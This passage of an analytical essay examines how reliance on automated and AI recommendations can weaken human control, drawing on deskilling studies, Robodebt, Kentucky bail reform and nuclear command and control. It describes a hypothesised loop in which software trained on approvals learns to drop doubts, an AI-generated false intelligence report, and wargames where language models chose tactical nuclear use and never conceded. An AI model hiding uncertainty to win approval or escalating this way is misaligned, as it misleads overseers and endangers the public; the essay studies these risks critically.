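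Not every experiment finds a loss of skill. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews several experiments, including a 2024 study by Karny and colleagues in which AI help improved performance while it was available and had no detectable effect on skill afterwards. In another, on high-school mathematics, unrestricted AI help harmed students' later unaided work, but a tutoring version designed to guide them largely avoided the harm.

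For catastrophic decisions, it matters a great deal whether people have lost the ability to judge without the machine or have only stopped making the effort. An official who sees that a decision is grave can start making the effort again within minutes, but can't regain a lost skill that quickly. If the short experiments mainly measure effort, their results apply more to a duty officer handling the thousandth routine alert than to a cabinet meeting on the night of an emergency.

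### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" by wearing down the skills it requires. Someone who approves an AI agent's steps has less occasion to look for evidence or weigh alternatives than someone who does the work. Over time, the approver gets worse at both and loses track of what the agent is doing. The approver then relies on shortcuts, such as trusting a plan because it reads fluently, and catches fewer mistakes.

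For measured evidence, they cite the Polish colonoscopy results, a study that recorded weaker brain connectivity in people writing essays with a chatbot, and experiments in which users took fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy. They also rely on software developers' own reports of boredom and of losing touch with the code they review. They infer from this that people who oversee agents for a long time become worse at catching errors. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but none of this evidence measures such a decline directly, and the Norwegian and Japanese results are a reason not to assume it.

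Their second claim is that poor oversight can feed back into training. Developers often use people's approvals to train or evaluate their systems. Suppose the ministry's tired analysts approve 98% of short, confident briefs but only 85% of briefs that list doubts about the data. A developer who counts approval as success will train the software to leave the doubts out, and the analysts will have even less to examine. Mitchell and colleagues call this a "potential" loop. They infer it from how such training works and do not report a case.

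The loop also arises only if approvals are used as training data. A model trained on actual hospital admissions to forecast future ones would avoid it, because those numbers do not depend on how tired an analyst was. Software that recommends closing a country has few real outcomes to learn from, so its developers may be more tempted to train it on experts' approvals.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that users evaluate a search engine's results but authorise an agent's actions, which is harder to do well. This reply is strong for agents that carry out long plans but weaker for a system that produces one brief a day, which a reader can evaluate much like any other document.

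### When nobody is left who can do the work

An institution can lose a skill even if none of its staff forgets it. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her time were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. An office might start with 20 analysts who can all estimate an epidemic's growth by hand. If a tenth of those with the skill leave each year and their replacements learn only the software, the number who can do it will keep falling.

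| Years since the software arrived | Analysts who can work without it |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 5 | 12 |
| 10 | 7 |
| 15 | 4 |
| 20 | 2 |

Keeping one such person on duty day and night takes about five people, so the office would lose that cover after 13 or 14 years. The colonoscopy studies do not test this kind of loss, because they followed doctors who already had the skill. There is some evidence that newcomers learn less when they use AI. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* describes a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which programmers with access to AI understood an unfamiliar code library less well than those without it, though how they used the AI also seemed to matter.

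A fallback also needs data and procedures. In the ministry, it would include a way to get the sewage readings without the software, an older model that still runs, a list of hospital doctors who will answer the phone, and a rule for who makes decisions when the system is down. Each of these costs money every year and in most years appears to do nothing, so each is easy to cut. Once they are gone, a minister who distrusts a recommendation can still refuse it, but she has only a guess to act on instead.

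The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* proposes asking whether the person in the loop "could still do the job without the AI". The essay offers no new data and argues from examples, such as a lawyer who reviews machine-drafted contracts for two years and no longer writes any. Its test is stricter than necessary, because a rough estimate that takes a day and is off by a fifth would still expose a forecast that is wrong by a factor of three. An office can therefore lose much of its old skill, provided it keeps enough to detect a large error.

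### Decisions nobody has practised

No leader since 1945 has ordered the use of nuclear weapons in war, and no government has yet deliberately cooled the planet. Leaders have never made such decisions routinely, so automation cannot deskill them in Bainbridge's sense. This weakens the erosion argument, because a head of government who cannot judge a launch recommendation unaided may have been no better at it before the government adopted the software. Whatever competence leaders have comes mostly from exercises and advisers, and a government can keep running exercises regardless of the software it buys.

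But the watch officers and modellers who advise leaders do have a skill, maintained by daily practice, that they could lose. Because these decisions are rare, a leader may have no experience of them and so depend on advisers more than an experienced leader would. This makes the loss of the advisers' skill more damaging.

Exercises may also be a poor replacement for routine work. Seven of Casner's 16 pilots said their airline training at least sometimes included practice with puzzling instrument readings, but they did no better than the others in any of the three failures. Seven is a small number, but Casner and colleagues suggest a worrying explanation, that such training may cover only a few familiar failures. Bainbridge had already observed that nobody can simulate an unknown fault. She recommended teaching general strategies and using events that the trainer knows about but the trainees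 do not. She also found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence.

Officials practise judgement in an exercise only if the software is sometimes wrong or switched off. If it is always right, they rehearse approving what it recommends. Exercises in which the software fails or is absent are also how an institution could find out early that its officials are losing the skill. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because a plant with frequent alarms gives its operators practice every day, while one that almost never fails gives them none. Officers who watch a warning system that has worked for decades also lack this practice.

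## Blame, staffing and competition inside institutions

An official can have the evidence, time and skill to see that a recommendation is probably wrong, and still approve it. The minister who signed within a minute remembered a colleague who had to explain himself to a parliamentary committee after delaying an earlier recommendation. She could not think of anyone who had faced the committee for following the software.

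### When overriding pays

Take an official who considers only the blame she risks. She thinks there is a chance p that the recommendation is wrong. Approving a wrong recommendation would cost her b₁, overriding a correct one would cost her b₂, and a correct decision costs her nothing. Her expected cost is p × b₁ if she approves and (1 − p) × b₂ if she overrides. Overriding therefore pays only when

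p × b₁ > (1 − p) × b₂

which is the same as

p > b₂ ÷ (b₁ + b₂)

| Blame for a wrong override, compared with a wrong approval | Chance of machine error above which overriding pays |
|---|---|
| One ninth as much | 10% |
| The same | 50% |
| Three times as much | 75% |
| Nine times as much | 90% |

If a wrong override would harm an official nine times as much as a wrong approval, she protects herself by approving even when she is 80 per cent sure that the machine is wrong. She doesn't believe the machine, so this is not automation bias. An hour of checking could raise her estimate of the chance of error from 20 to 80 per cent without changing her decision. Her judgement could change the outcome only if she became more than 90 per cent sure of an error, which is rare in an unfamiliar case.

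The blame the minister risks with each choice depends partly on what other people can find out later. If she refuses to close the airports and an outbreak follows, everyone will know that she refused, but if she closes them needlessly, her critics will struggle to prove it because nobody can observe what would have happened with the airports open.

The formula leaves out any reward to the official for a justified override. If that reward is r, the threshold falls to b₂ ÷ (b₁ + b₂ + r). With b₁ at 1 and b₂ at 9, an r of 8 would bring it back to 50 per cent. Few offices reward people for averting disasters, so r is usually small.

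It also leaves out conscience. Suppose the official cares 40 times as much about the public harm from either mistake as about the blame for a wrong approval. The threshold becomes (9 + 40) ÷ (10 + 80), or about 54 per cent, so blame hardly matters. A president deciding whether to start a nuclear war is probably in this position. A duty officer who sees each alert as routine has more reason to consider how a mistake would affect their next performance review.

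### The moral crumple zone

The formula does not account for whether people deserve the blame they get. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes accidents in which the public blamed the nearest human operator for the failure of a system that the operator barely controlled. The term compares the operator, who absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

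One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed the accident primarily on human error. The presidential commission found systemic problems and called for better control-room design, but also wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

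Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots raised the nose when they should have lowered it. The stall warning stopped at the steepest angles and sounded again whenever a pilot lowered the nose. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors on this model, but American news coverage focused on the pilots. Under the certification rules, the autopilot counted as working correctly as long as it gave the pilot the specified time to take over, so officially only the pilot could fail.

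The operators at Three Mile Island were blamed for overriding an automatic safety system that was right, and the pilots took over from an autopilot that had quit, so neither accident involved a person approving a machine's bad recommendation. Elish's closest case to a wrong approval is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. Soon afterwards, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. Federal investigators later reported that the software had misidentified the pedestrian and that the car's own safety features were switched off in autonomous mode.

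Officials may follow a machine for protection even when doing so can bring a lot of blame, because the threshold depends on the ratio of b₁ to b₂. A public disaster could raise b₁ from 1 to 10 and b₂ from 9 to 90, which would expose the official to ten times as much blame but leave the threshold at 90 per cent. The protection and the blame can also go to different people. After a needless closure, the minister can say that she followed a validated system, while the epidemiologist who forwarded the recommendation has to explain the duplicate sewage files.

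An institution could lower the threshold for refusing by punishing wrong approvals more severely. Its officials would then refuse more often, but many of the extra refusals would be mistakes unless the officials could also tell good recommendations from bad ones.

Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, mostly in the United States, and does not estimate how often crumple zones occur. She also gives a counterexample from the mid-1980s, when a software fault caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give several patients massive overdoses. Journalists and plaintiffs blamed the machine and its manufacturer. The technicians had no way of noticing the fault, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiry. A false missile warning or a botched border closure would probably be more like Three Mile Island, with a sudden crisis, intense coverage and a named person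 on duty.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which demanded repayment of supposed welfare overpayments, is a well-documented case of an institution that kept approving a machine's results after its own experts had objected. The blog post *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces much of the overview of the royal commission's report on the scheme.

The Department of Human Services had long compared the income people declared with the income employers reported to the tax office. Each year its officers reviewed the 20,000 or so files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. They contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to give details. Robodebt, which the department piloted in 2015 and launched in full in September 2016, replaced most of this with an online process. The software prompted the recipient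 to explain the discrepancy. If the recipient did not answer, or confirmed the employer's total, the software spread that total evenly over the period the employer had given, often a whole year.

The law based benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight. Someone who earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, would have earned 26,000 dollars that year. Averaging would turn this into 1,000 dollars a fortnight, including the 13 fortnights in which the person earned nothing, and the software would raise a debt for benefits the person had been entitled to.

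Any officer with the payslips could have checked the arithmetic, but the system was designed to keep officers away from the cases. Recipients had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. The designers deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters, and officers had instructions to send people back to the website. By late January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those in the online system.

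The department had evidence of the problem before the scheme began. A summary of the commission's report released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet describes a 2014 internal analysis in which just over 95 per cent of the debts calculated by averaging differed from the manually calculated amount. The same year, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, warned that averaging might be inconsistent with it. Officials then removed every mention of averaging from the proposal and told the cabinet that the method of calculation would not change. The ministers had full legal authority over the scheme, but they approved it using papers that omitted its main feature.

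Later objections met the same resistance. The commission found that the head of the department failed to engage with concerns she received from a whistleblower and another employee in January 2017. Officials in both departments misled the Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme. In March a tribunal ruled that averaging did not provide enough evidence of a debt. The department effectively accepted the ruling by not appealing, but it kept averaging. The commission inferred that the department's chief lawyer did not recommend independent legal advice because she knew its executives did not want it. In the formula, b₂ was high for anyone who objected, while recipients bore most of the harm from wrong approvals.

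In 2017 the minister restored a manual step before the system could calculate a debt by averaging. The commission found that this was partly to repair the scheme's public image. Over the next three financial years, the department still used averaging for between about 52 and 66 per cent of debts. The manual step could not fix the scheme because the rules still required staff to use the wrong figure.

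The government stopped raising debts solely by averaging in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General had advised on its legality, and closed the scheme in June 2020. It had budgeted for savings of almost 4.8 billion Australian dollars, but the scheme ended with a net cost of about 565 million. The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after being caught up in the scheme. It called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal" and wrote that removing the human element at the outset "was a key factor in the harm it did" (quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*). The Robodebt Royal Commission's *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) contains 57 recommendations, including genuine consultation with frontline staff on new programmes and better ways for them to report problems. Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission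 (NACC, 2026) later found that two of the six people referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct.

Robodebt differs in two ways from the gradual erosion described here. Its leaders removed human checks on purpose, to save money. Several of the officials who protected the scheme also knew what was wrong with it, so they were not simply trusting the software. The case is therefore good evidence of what officials risk by objecting, but not of how much they trust machines.

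The scheme also lasted about three and a half years after newspapers exposed its errors, even though many people could show that their debts were wrong. A long-running climate programme might continue similarly while objections accumulate in draft memos. A nuclear alert would be over before anyone outside could object, and it would leave no series of individual complaints to learn from.

### Kentucky's judges

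Judges in Kentucky also had a machine's recommendation, but followed it less over time. When police there arrest someone, a court officer telephones a judge, who decides within minutes whether the person must post money to leave jail. In early 2011 the judges already heard the person's risk level (low, moderate or high), which a checklist produced from facts such as earlier failures to appear in court. From June 2011 a new state law also recommended releasing everyone at low or moderate risk without money bail. That covered about 90 per cent of cases, whereas judges had been releasing only 32 per cent of people on those terms.

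*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) could separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a prediction because the risk levels stayed the same. Using about 131,000 bail decisions up to June 2013, Albright compared the cases that now came with a recommendation to the high-risk cases that did not. The recommendation raised the share of lenient decisions by 10 to 15 percentage points, an increase of around half. The judges had learned nothing new about the defendants, so Albright suggests that the recommendation protected them from blame, because they could point to the legislature if a released person committed a crime.

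That fits the blame formula, because a lower b₁ makes approval safer. But Albright did not measure blame directly, and some judges may simply have done what lawmakers wanted.

Megan Stevenson, a law professor who studied the same reform over a longer period, found that the effect faded. The share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by early 2016, according to The Intercept (2020). Stevenson said judges "were going back to their prior ways."

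The formula offers one explanation for the decline, though habit could explain it equally well. A judge who overrode the recommendation and set money bail risked very little. If the defendant stayed in jail, nobody could learn whether release would have been safe, and if the defendant got out and committed a crime, the judge looked prudent. So b₂ was close to zero, while a judge who followed the recommendation could still be blamed if the defendant committed a new crime. Overriding was also easy, since a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

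A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) reports that some judges followed the recommendations attached to such tools most of the time and others only rarely. Albright found that judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendations, so the same advice widened the gap between Black and white defendants with the same score.

Kentucky is a clear counterexample to the idea that deference always grows with use. But the judges went back to what they had done before, and neither study shows that they overrode the tool mainly where it was wrong, so this is not evidence that they recovered their independent judgement. A health minister would not necessarily drift away from her software as the judges did from theirs. Their old habit was caution, and the tool recommended taking a visible risk. Software that recommends closing airports favours caution, so a minister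 has less to gain by ignoring it. If it recommended keeping airports open during an alarming outbreak, she might override it as readily as the judges did.

### Gradual disempowerment

Blame influences individual officials, but hiring and competition with rivals also change institutions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that a society's institutions respond to people partly because laws and elections make them, and partly because they need human labour and judgement. A ministry that depends on 300 analysts has to recruit them, persuade them and accept the risk that they will refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. If software does their work, the ministry no longer needs their cooperation, even if no law changes.

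Competition then puts institutions that keep slower human steps at a disadvantage, so human review can become rare even if no company dismisses a reviewer. Suppose that some companies sell epidemic forecasts made by software alone, while others have people review every forecast. If the software-only companies start with 10 per cent of the market and their sales grow by 20 per cent a year relative to those of the others, they will have 41 per cent of the market after ten years and 81 per cent after twenty.

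Kulveit and colleagues argue that such pressures, acting on many parts of society at once, could erode human influence to the point of an existential catastrophe, even without a hostile AI or any single technical breakthrough. They think preventing this would take international coordination, regulation and much new research. Losing control over a nuclear or pandemic decision would be a small part of this process, and it could happen even if their larger argument is wrong.

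Robodebt counts against the premise that institutions listen to people because they need their labour. When the online system failed, the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary and agency staff to deal with the public. Some employees and their union objected strongly, but the scheme continued. An institution can evidently ignore workers it needs, especially if it can replace those who leave. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that labour is only one source of influence among several, and that the courts, which helped to end the scheme, still depended on human judges and lawyers.

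*Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026) objects that gradual scenarios such as this one assume uninterrupted technological progress while people lose influence. Disempowerment takes time, so it could stop halfway if early disruption led voters to restrict the technology or a famous failure made institutions abandon it. The best reply is that a pause helps only if people can still take the work back, and an office that has lost its analysts and its older models may keep the software because it has no alternative.

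Another objection is that people could use AI to protect their influence, for example by having it warn them when an institution stops responding to the public. This might work well where citizens or legislators control the warning system. But a minister who uses software to judge whether she relies on software too much is still depending on it for that judgment. Even an institution that receives a sound warning may fear falling behind others if it slows down alone.

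Competition is also too weak in some institutions to support the argument. A country has one health ministry and at most one nuclear command, and neither goes bankrupt if it keeps a slow human review. Armed forces do feel pressure from foreign rivals to decide faster, but a health ministry feels it mostly through its suppliers and its budget. Budget pressure can still be enough to remove human review. Australia's government took compliance officers out of debt reviews to save money, although no competitor forced it to.

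## Nuclear warning and launch decisions

A country's nuclear command faces no commercial competition, but in a missile attack it would have less time to decide than any office described so far. A minister worried about a new virus has days, while a US president who hears that missiles may be on their way would have minutes to judge whether the report is true and whether to fire back.

### From satellite to launch order

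Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the sensors, networks, procedures and people through which a state oversees its nuclear weapons and orders their use. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that the American version consists of 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space. The Pentagon is replacing many of them. The Congressional Research Service explains elsewhere that together these systems gather information about threats, bring it to the president with possible responses, and carry the president's choice to the forces.

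If Russia fired land-based missiles at the United States, American infrared satellites would detect the hot exhaust after about one minute, according to a timeline by Global Zero (2020), a group that campaigns to eliminate nuclear weapons. The satellites would send the data straight to several warning centres, including those of NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks, and Strategic Command, which runs the US nuclear forces. The teams on duty would have to decide whether they were looking at an attack, a harmless launch or a fault.

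After a warning of a possible attack, the president joins an emergency conference with the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other military advisers. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), the advisers present their assessment and the head of Strategic Command explains the options for retaliation. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, points out that the president needs nobody else's agreement to order a launch and that the order cannot be taken back if the alarm proves false.

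Missiles launched from Russian territory would reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines near the coast in about half that time. Analysts expect the president to have less than 10 minutes of that time to decide whether to launch, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020). American missiles also need time to escape the attack. A 1975 RAND report, cited by the National Security Archive (2019), put the time from the president's decision until the missiles are high in the air at about seven minutes.

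| | Attack from Russian territory | Attack from nearby submarines |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Satellite detection | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| From the president's decision until US missiles are high in the air | 7 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Left for assessment, conference and decision | 22 minutes | 7 minutes |

If the president takes 10 of the 22 minutes to decide, 12 remain for the duty teams to assess the warning and for aides to find the president and set up the conference. In a submarine attack, all of this would have to fit into seven minutes. These figures are rough because they combine estimates made decades apart, but they show why saving a minute in assessment matters.

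### Launch on warning

The timetable is this tight only if the president wants to launch on warning, which means firing nuclear missiles after sensors report an attack but before the incoming warheads land. Land-based missiles sit in silos whose positions an enemy knows, so a first strike could destroy them on the ground. In a 1968 history, Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, suggested that "a fire on warning doctrine was the best military answer" to submarine attacks on the silos. Declassified documents at the National Security Archive show that launch on warning and a closely related option, launch under attack, entered American war plans and official policy under Presidents Carter and Reagan. The documents also include criticism from inside the Carter administration.

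The president does not have to launch before warheads arrive. Missile submarines at sea are hard to find, so a president could wait to see whether warheads explode and still retaliate. Waiting might let a real attack destroy the country's silo missiles, but it avoids starting a nuclear war over a false alarm.

Let W be the loss from waiting when the attack is real, F the loss from launching when it is not, and p the chance that it is real. Launching then does less expected harm than waiting only when

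p > F ÷ (F + W)

If a needless nuclear war is 20 times as bad as losing the silo missiles, the president should launch only when more than 95 per cent sure. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold is 99.9 per cent. The formula assumes that launching would fully avoid the loss of the missiles, W. This assumption favours launching.

Launch on warning is the hardest case for meaningful human control because it strains every condition for control at once. A president can check a report of a missile over the Arctic only through sensors and the people who read them, and has less than ten minutes to decide. No president has practised the decision outside exercises. The president is completely free by law to refuse, but refusing may look like giving up part of the country's forces, and a launch cannot be undone. The Congressional Research Service cites Michael Hayden, a former director of the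 CIA, who said that the system exists to act fast and is "not designed to debate the decision."

Human control at the top was therefore weak long before anyone proposed using AI. A president who has only minutes to pick from prepared options, relying on other people's assessment, may already be close to giving only formal approval. The argument that AI could erode human control thus applies less to the president than to the duty teams, who decide whether to call the president.

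In a defence act for 2019, Congress ordered a study of the benefits and risks of giving presidents more time to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In the resulting Institute for Defense Analyses study, *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, Chambers, Warden and colleagues acknowledge the worry that the United States might launch on a false warning.

### Perimeter and the other nuclear states

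The Soviet Union tried a different solution to the same problem, which was to make sure that it could retaliate after its leaders were dead. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes the resulting system, called Perimeter or Dead Hand. Once someone switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to search for a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it detected one, it checked whether a communications link to the leadership still worked. If the link had failed, the system treated the leaders as dead and passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker.

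On this account, an officer still made the last decision, although Perimeter is often described as a machine that could start a nuclear war by itself. That officer would probably have had little information beyond the system's reports. Perimeter may also have reduced the danger of a launch on warning, because leaders who are sure that their country can retaliate after their deaths have less reason to launch before they have proof of an attack.

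Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs its own dead hand because stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons leave less time to respond. Few experts support automating the launch itself. Little public information exists about the other nuclear-armed states' internal procedures or Perimeter's present condition. Jack Shanahan writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that in some of those states, nuclear and ordinary military systems are even less clearly separated than in the United States. Shanahan is a retired US Air Force lieutenant general who once led Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the targeting software used in Iran.

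### The false alarms of 1979 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and other American command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack because a training scenario had got into the live computer system. Fighter aircraft took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, though the president was not aboard. Officers then checked the satellites and radars directly, found no sign of missiles, and concluded within minutes that the alarm was false. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip put false counts of incoming missiles on command-post displays, and again the sensors showed no missiles.

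On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported an American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the computer was wrong and did not report the warning to his superiors as a real attack. Schwartz and Horowitz write that such a report could have led Soviet leaders to order immediate retaliation. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for missile exhaust.

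The Americans recognized the false alarm in 1979 because they had evidence that had not passed through the faulty computers. Petrov had no such evidence when he made his decision, because ground radars could not yet have seen missiles that far away. He later explained that a real first strike would be unlikely to begin with five missiles, and that he did not trust the new system. So he relied on his own idea of what an attack would look like, which he had formed without the machine's help.

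A warning service that combined all its sensors in one piece of software could lose the safeguard that worked in 1979, unless officers could still check each sensor's data separately. Petrov's safeguard is easier to lose unnoticed because it depended on an officer who understood how the system worked and had reasons to doubt it. Officers have fewer such reasons after a system has produced good results for decades. The automation experiments suggest that people miss more errors when an aid is almost always right.

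Stories like Petrov's are weak evidence of how often human judgement prevents disaster. Nobody knows what would have happened if he had reported an attack. His superiors might have waited for radar confirmation, or a general might have reasoned as he did. All known false alarms ended without a launch, but a small number of alarms is too little evidence that the risk is low. If there have been ten serious ones, each with the same chance of a mistaken launch, that chance could still be as high as 26 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. With a hundred alarms, the upper limit would be 3 per cent.

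These incidents also do not show that people judge warnings better than machines do. People loaded the training scenario that caused one of the false alarms, and an officer who distrusts every alarm will also dismiss a real one. Good automated checks might have recognised that sunlight on clouds had caused a false alarm sooner than Petrov judged it to be false.

VRYAN, a less famous Soviet program that estimated the risk of an American first strike, better illustrates the problem of machine-prepared evidence. According to a 1990 report by a US presidential advisory board, cited by Schwartz and Horowitz, the Soviets fed it selected data that tended to confirm what they already believed about American aggression. Its biased results contributed to a scare in November 1983, when Soviet forces raised their nuclear readiness during Able Archer, a NATO exercise. The error came from the choice of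 data, not from a failed chip or a dazzled sensor, so a duty officer looking for a malfunction would have found none. Much of what decision-support software now does is select data.

### Where AI is in the chain now

Experts seem to disagree about how far AI has already entered nuclear decisions. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. In June 2026, Scharre and Depp wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. In September 2026, Isabelle Williams reported in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that AI was already entering parts of the nuclear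 enterprise.

Most of the disagreement comes from conflating the authority to launch, the NC3 systems that serve it, and the much larger set of military systems that supply NC3 with information.

| Part of the chain | Examples | Public evidence of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Launch authority | The president's decision | No sign of plans to hand it to a machine |
| NC3 | Warning satellites, protected communications | Work on cybersecurity; no sign of AI judging attacks |
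| Systems that feed it | Intelligence analysis, conventional sensors, planning tools | Already in use |

Williams is mainly describing the last row. She lists intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting, decision support and the wider information environment as uses, and her evidence comes from conventional wars such as those in Ukraine and Iran. Shanahan expected the same development a year earlier, calling indirect integration "all but certain". Scharre and Depp mention cybersecurity as an area where work on AI in NC3 itself continues. A mistake in software that looks for network intruders could cut off or corrupt a warning, even though that software doesn't decide whether a missile is real.

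The boundaries between the rows are also weakening. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2022 Pentagon strategy for connecting sensors and commanders across all the armed services. The strategy relies on AI to "make sense" of incoming data, and one of its five lines of effort is to integrate NC3. This plan makes it easier for an AI-written assessment from an ordinary intelligence office to reach people who decide on nuclear alerts, though it does not prove that AI will assess nuclear warnings.

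Shanahan worries most about leaders who do not know that generative AI has contributed to the assessments they use. A language model might summarise reports about troop movements for a conventional command, an analyst might use the summary in an estimate, and a nuclear planner might then assume the estimate was human work. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Most nuclear-armed states have pledged that people will control the use of their weapons, but these pledges do not cover AI-written summaries that feed into such assessments.

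An incident in the spring of 2026 shows how human control can begin to erode. During the war with Iran, a report circulated across the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, as CNN revealed in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). An analyst at US Special Operations Command had generated the report with a language model, and forces quickly prepared to intercept the ship, as retold in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026). Officials discovered the error shortly before the planned operation, according to *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error* (Mehta, 2026).

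Biddle's headline goes further than the evidence. Stopping a ship is far short of war, and people did catch the mistake. But they caught it after forces had begun acting on the report, and both countries involved have nuclear weapons. A crisis that began this way could reach a president as a question about Chinese behaviour, and the software's role in starting it might not be apparent.

### Threats that work better without a human

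A government can also give up human control on purpose. Schwartz and Horowitz tested an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling, who compared nuclear crises to two drivers heading straight for each other. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because only the other driver can still swerve. A leader who hands the launch decision to a machine might gain the same advantage.

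Their experiments used an imagined Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Everyone first read a vague warning from Vladimir Putin to NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft, and then an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used them. In one version of the threat Putin kept the final decision, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically. The researchers recruited 800 members of the British public in 2023 and about 1,060 more in 2024. They then surveyed 117 members of the British parliament, who read both versions.

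| Effect of automating the explicit threat | Public, 2023 | Members of parliament, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO crossed the line | 12 points higher | No significant difference |
| Willingness to cross the line | Strong opposition rose from 11% to 20% | Support about 9 points lower |
| Estimated risk of accidental use | 13 points higher | No significant difference |

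The second public survey omitted a sentence stressing that a computer would make the final decision. People still found the automated threat more believable, but the difference in their willingness to give in was no longer statistically significant. Making the threat explicit had a clearer effect than automating it. In the first survey, the share who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon rose from 35 per cent after the vague warning to 56 per cent after an explicit threat.

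The results for members of parliament are mixed, but they deserve the most weight because the members are closest to real decision-makers. The members were less willing to defy the machine even though they did not think it more likely to fire. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that they may have felt less certain of their estimates, or expected that giving in to a machine would be easier to explain to voters. In all versions with an explicit threat, respondents also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order. A real government would struggle to prove to an enemy that it had given up control, and it would gain no advantage from the threat if the enemy did not believe it.

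*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) concludes that states may be tempted to build such systems despite the danger. This would be open delegation rather than erosion, because a government would choose and announce it. But the temptation means that a government can have a strategic reason to weaken human control, in addition to the pressures of time and habit.

### What language models do in nuclear games

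If advisers consult language models in a crisis, it matters what the models tend to recommend. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two opposing nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action. The 30 available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

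Claude used at least tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the game replaced its move with a more extreme one to simulate an accident. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even a minimal one.

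GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. This is worrying for launch on warning, which has the shortest deadline. But only some scenarios had deadlines, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time from that of the scenarios' other details.

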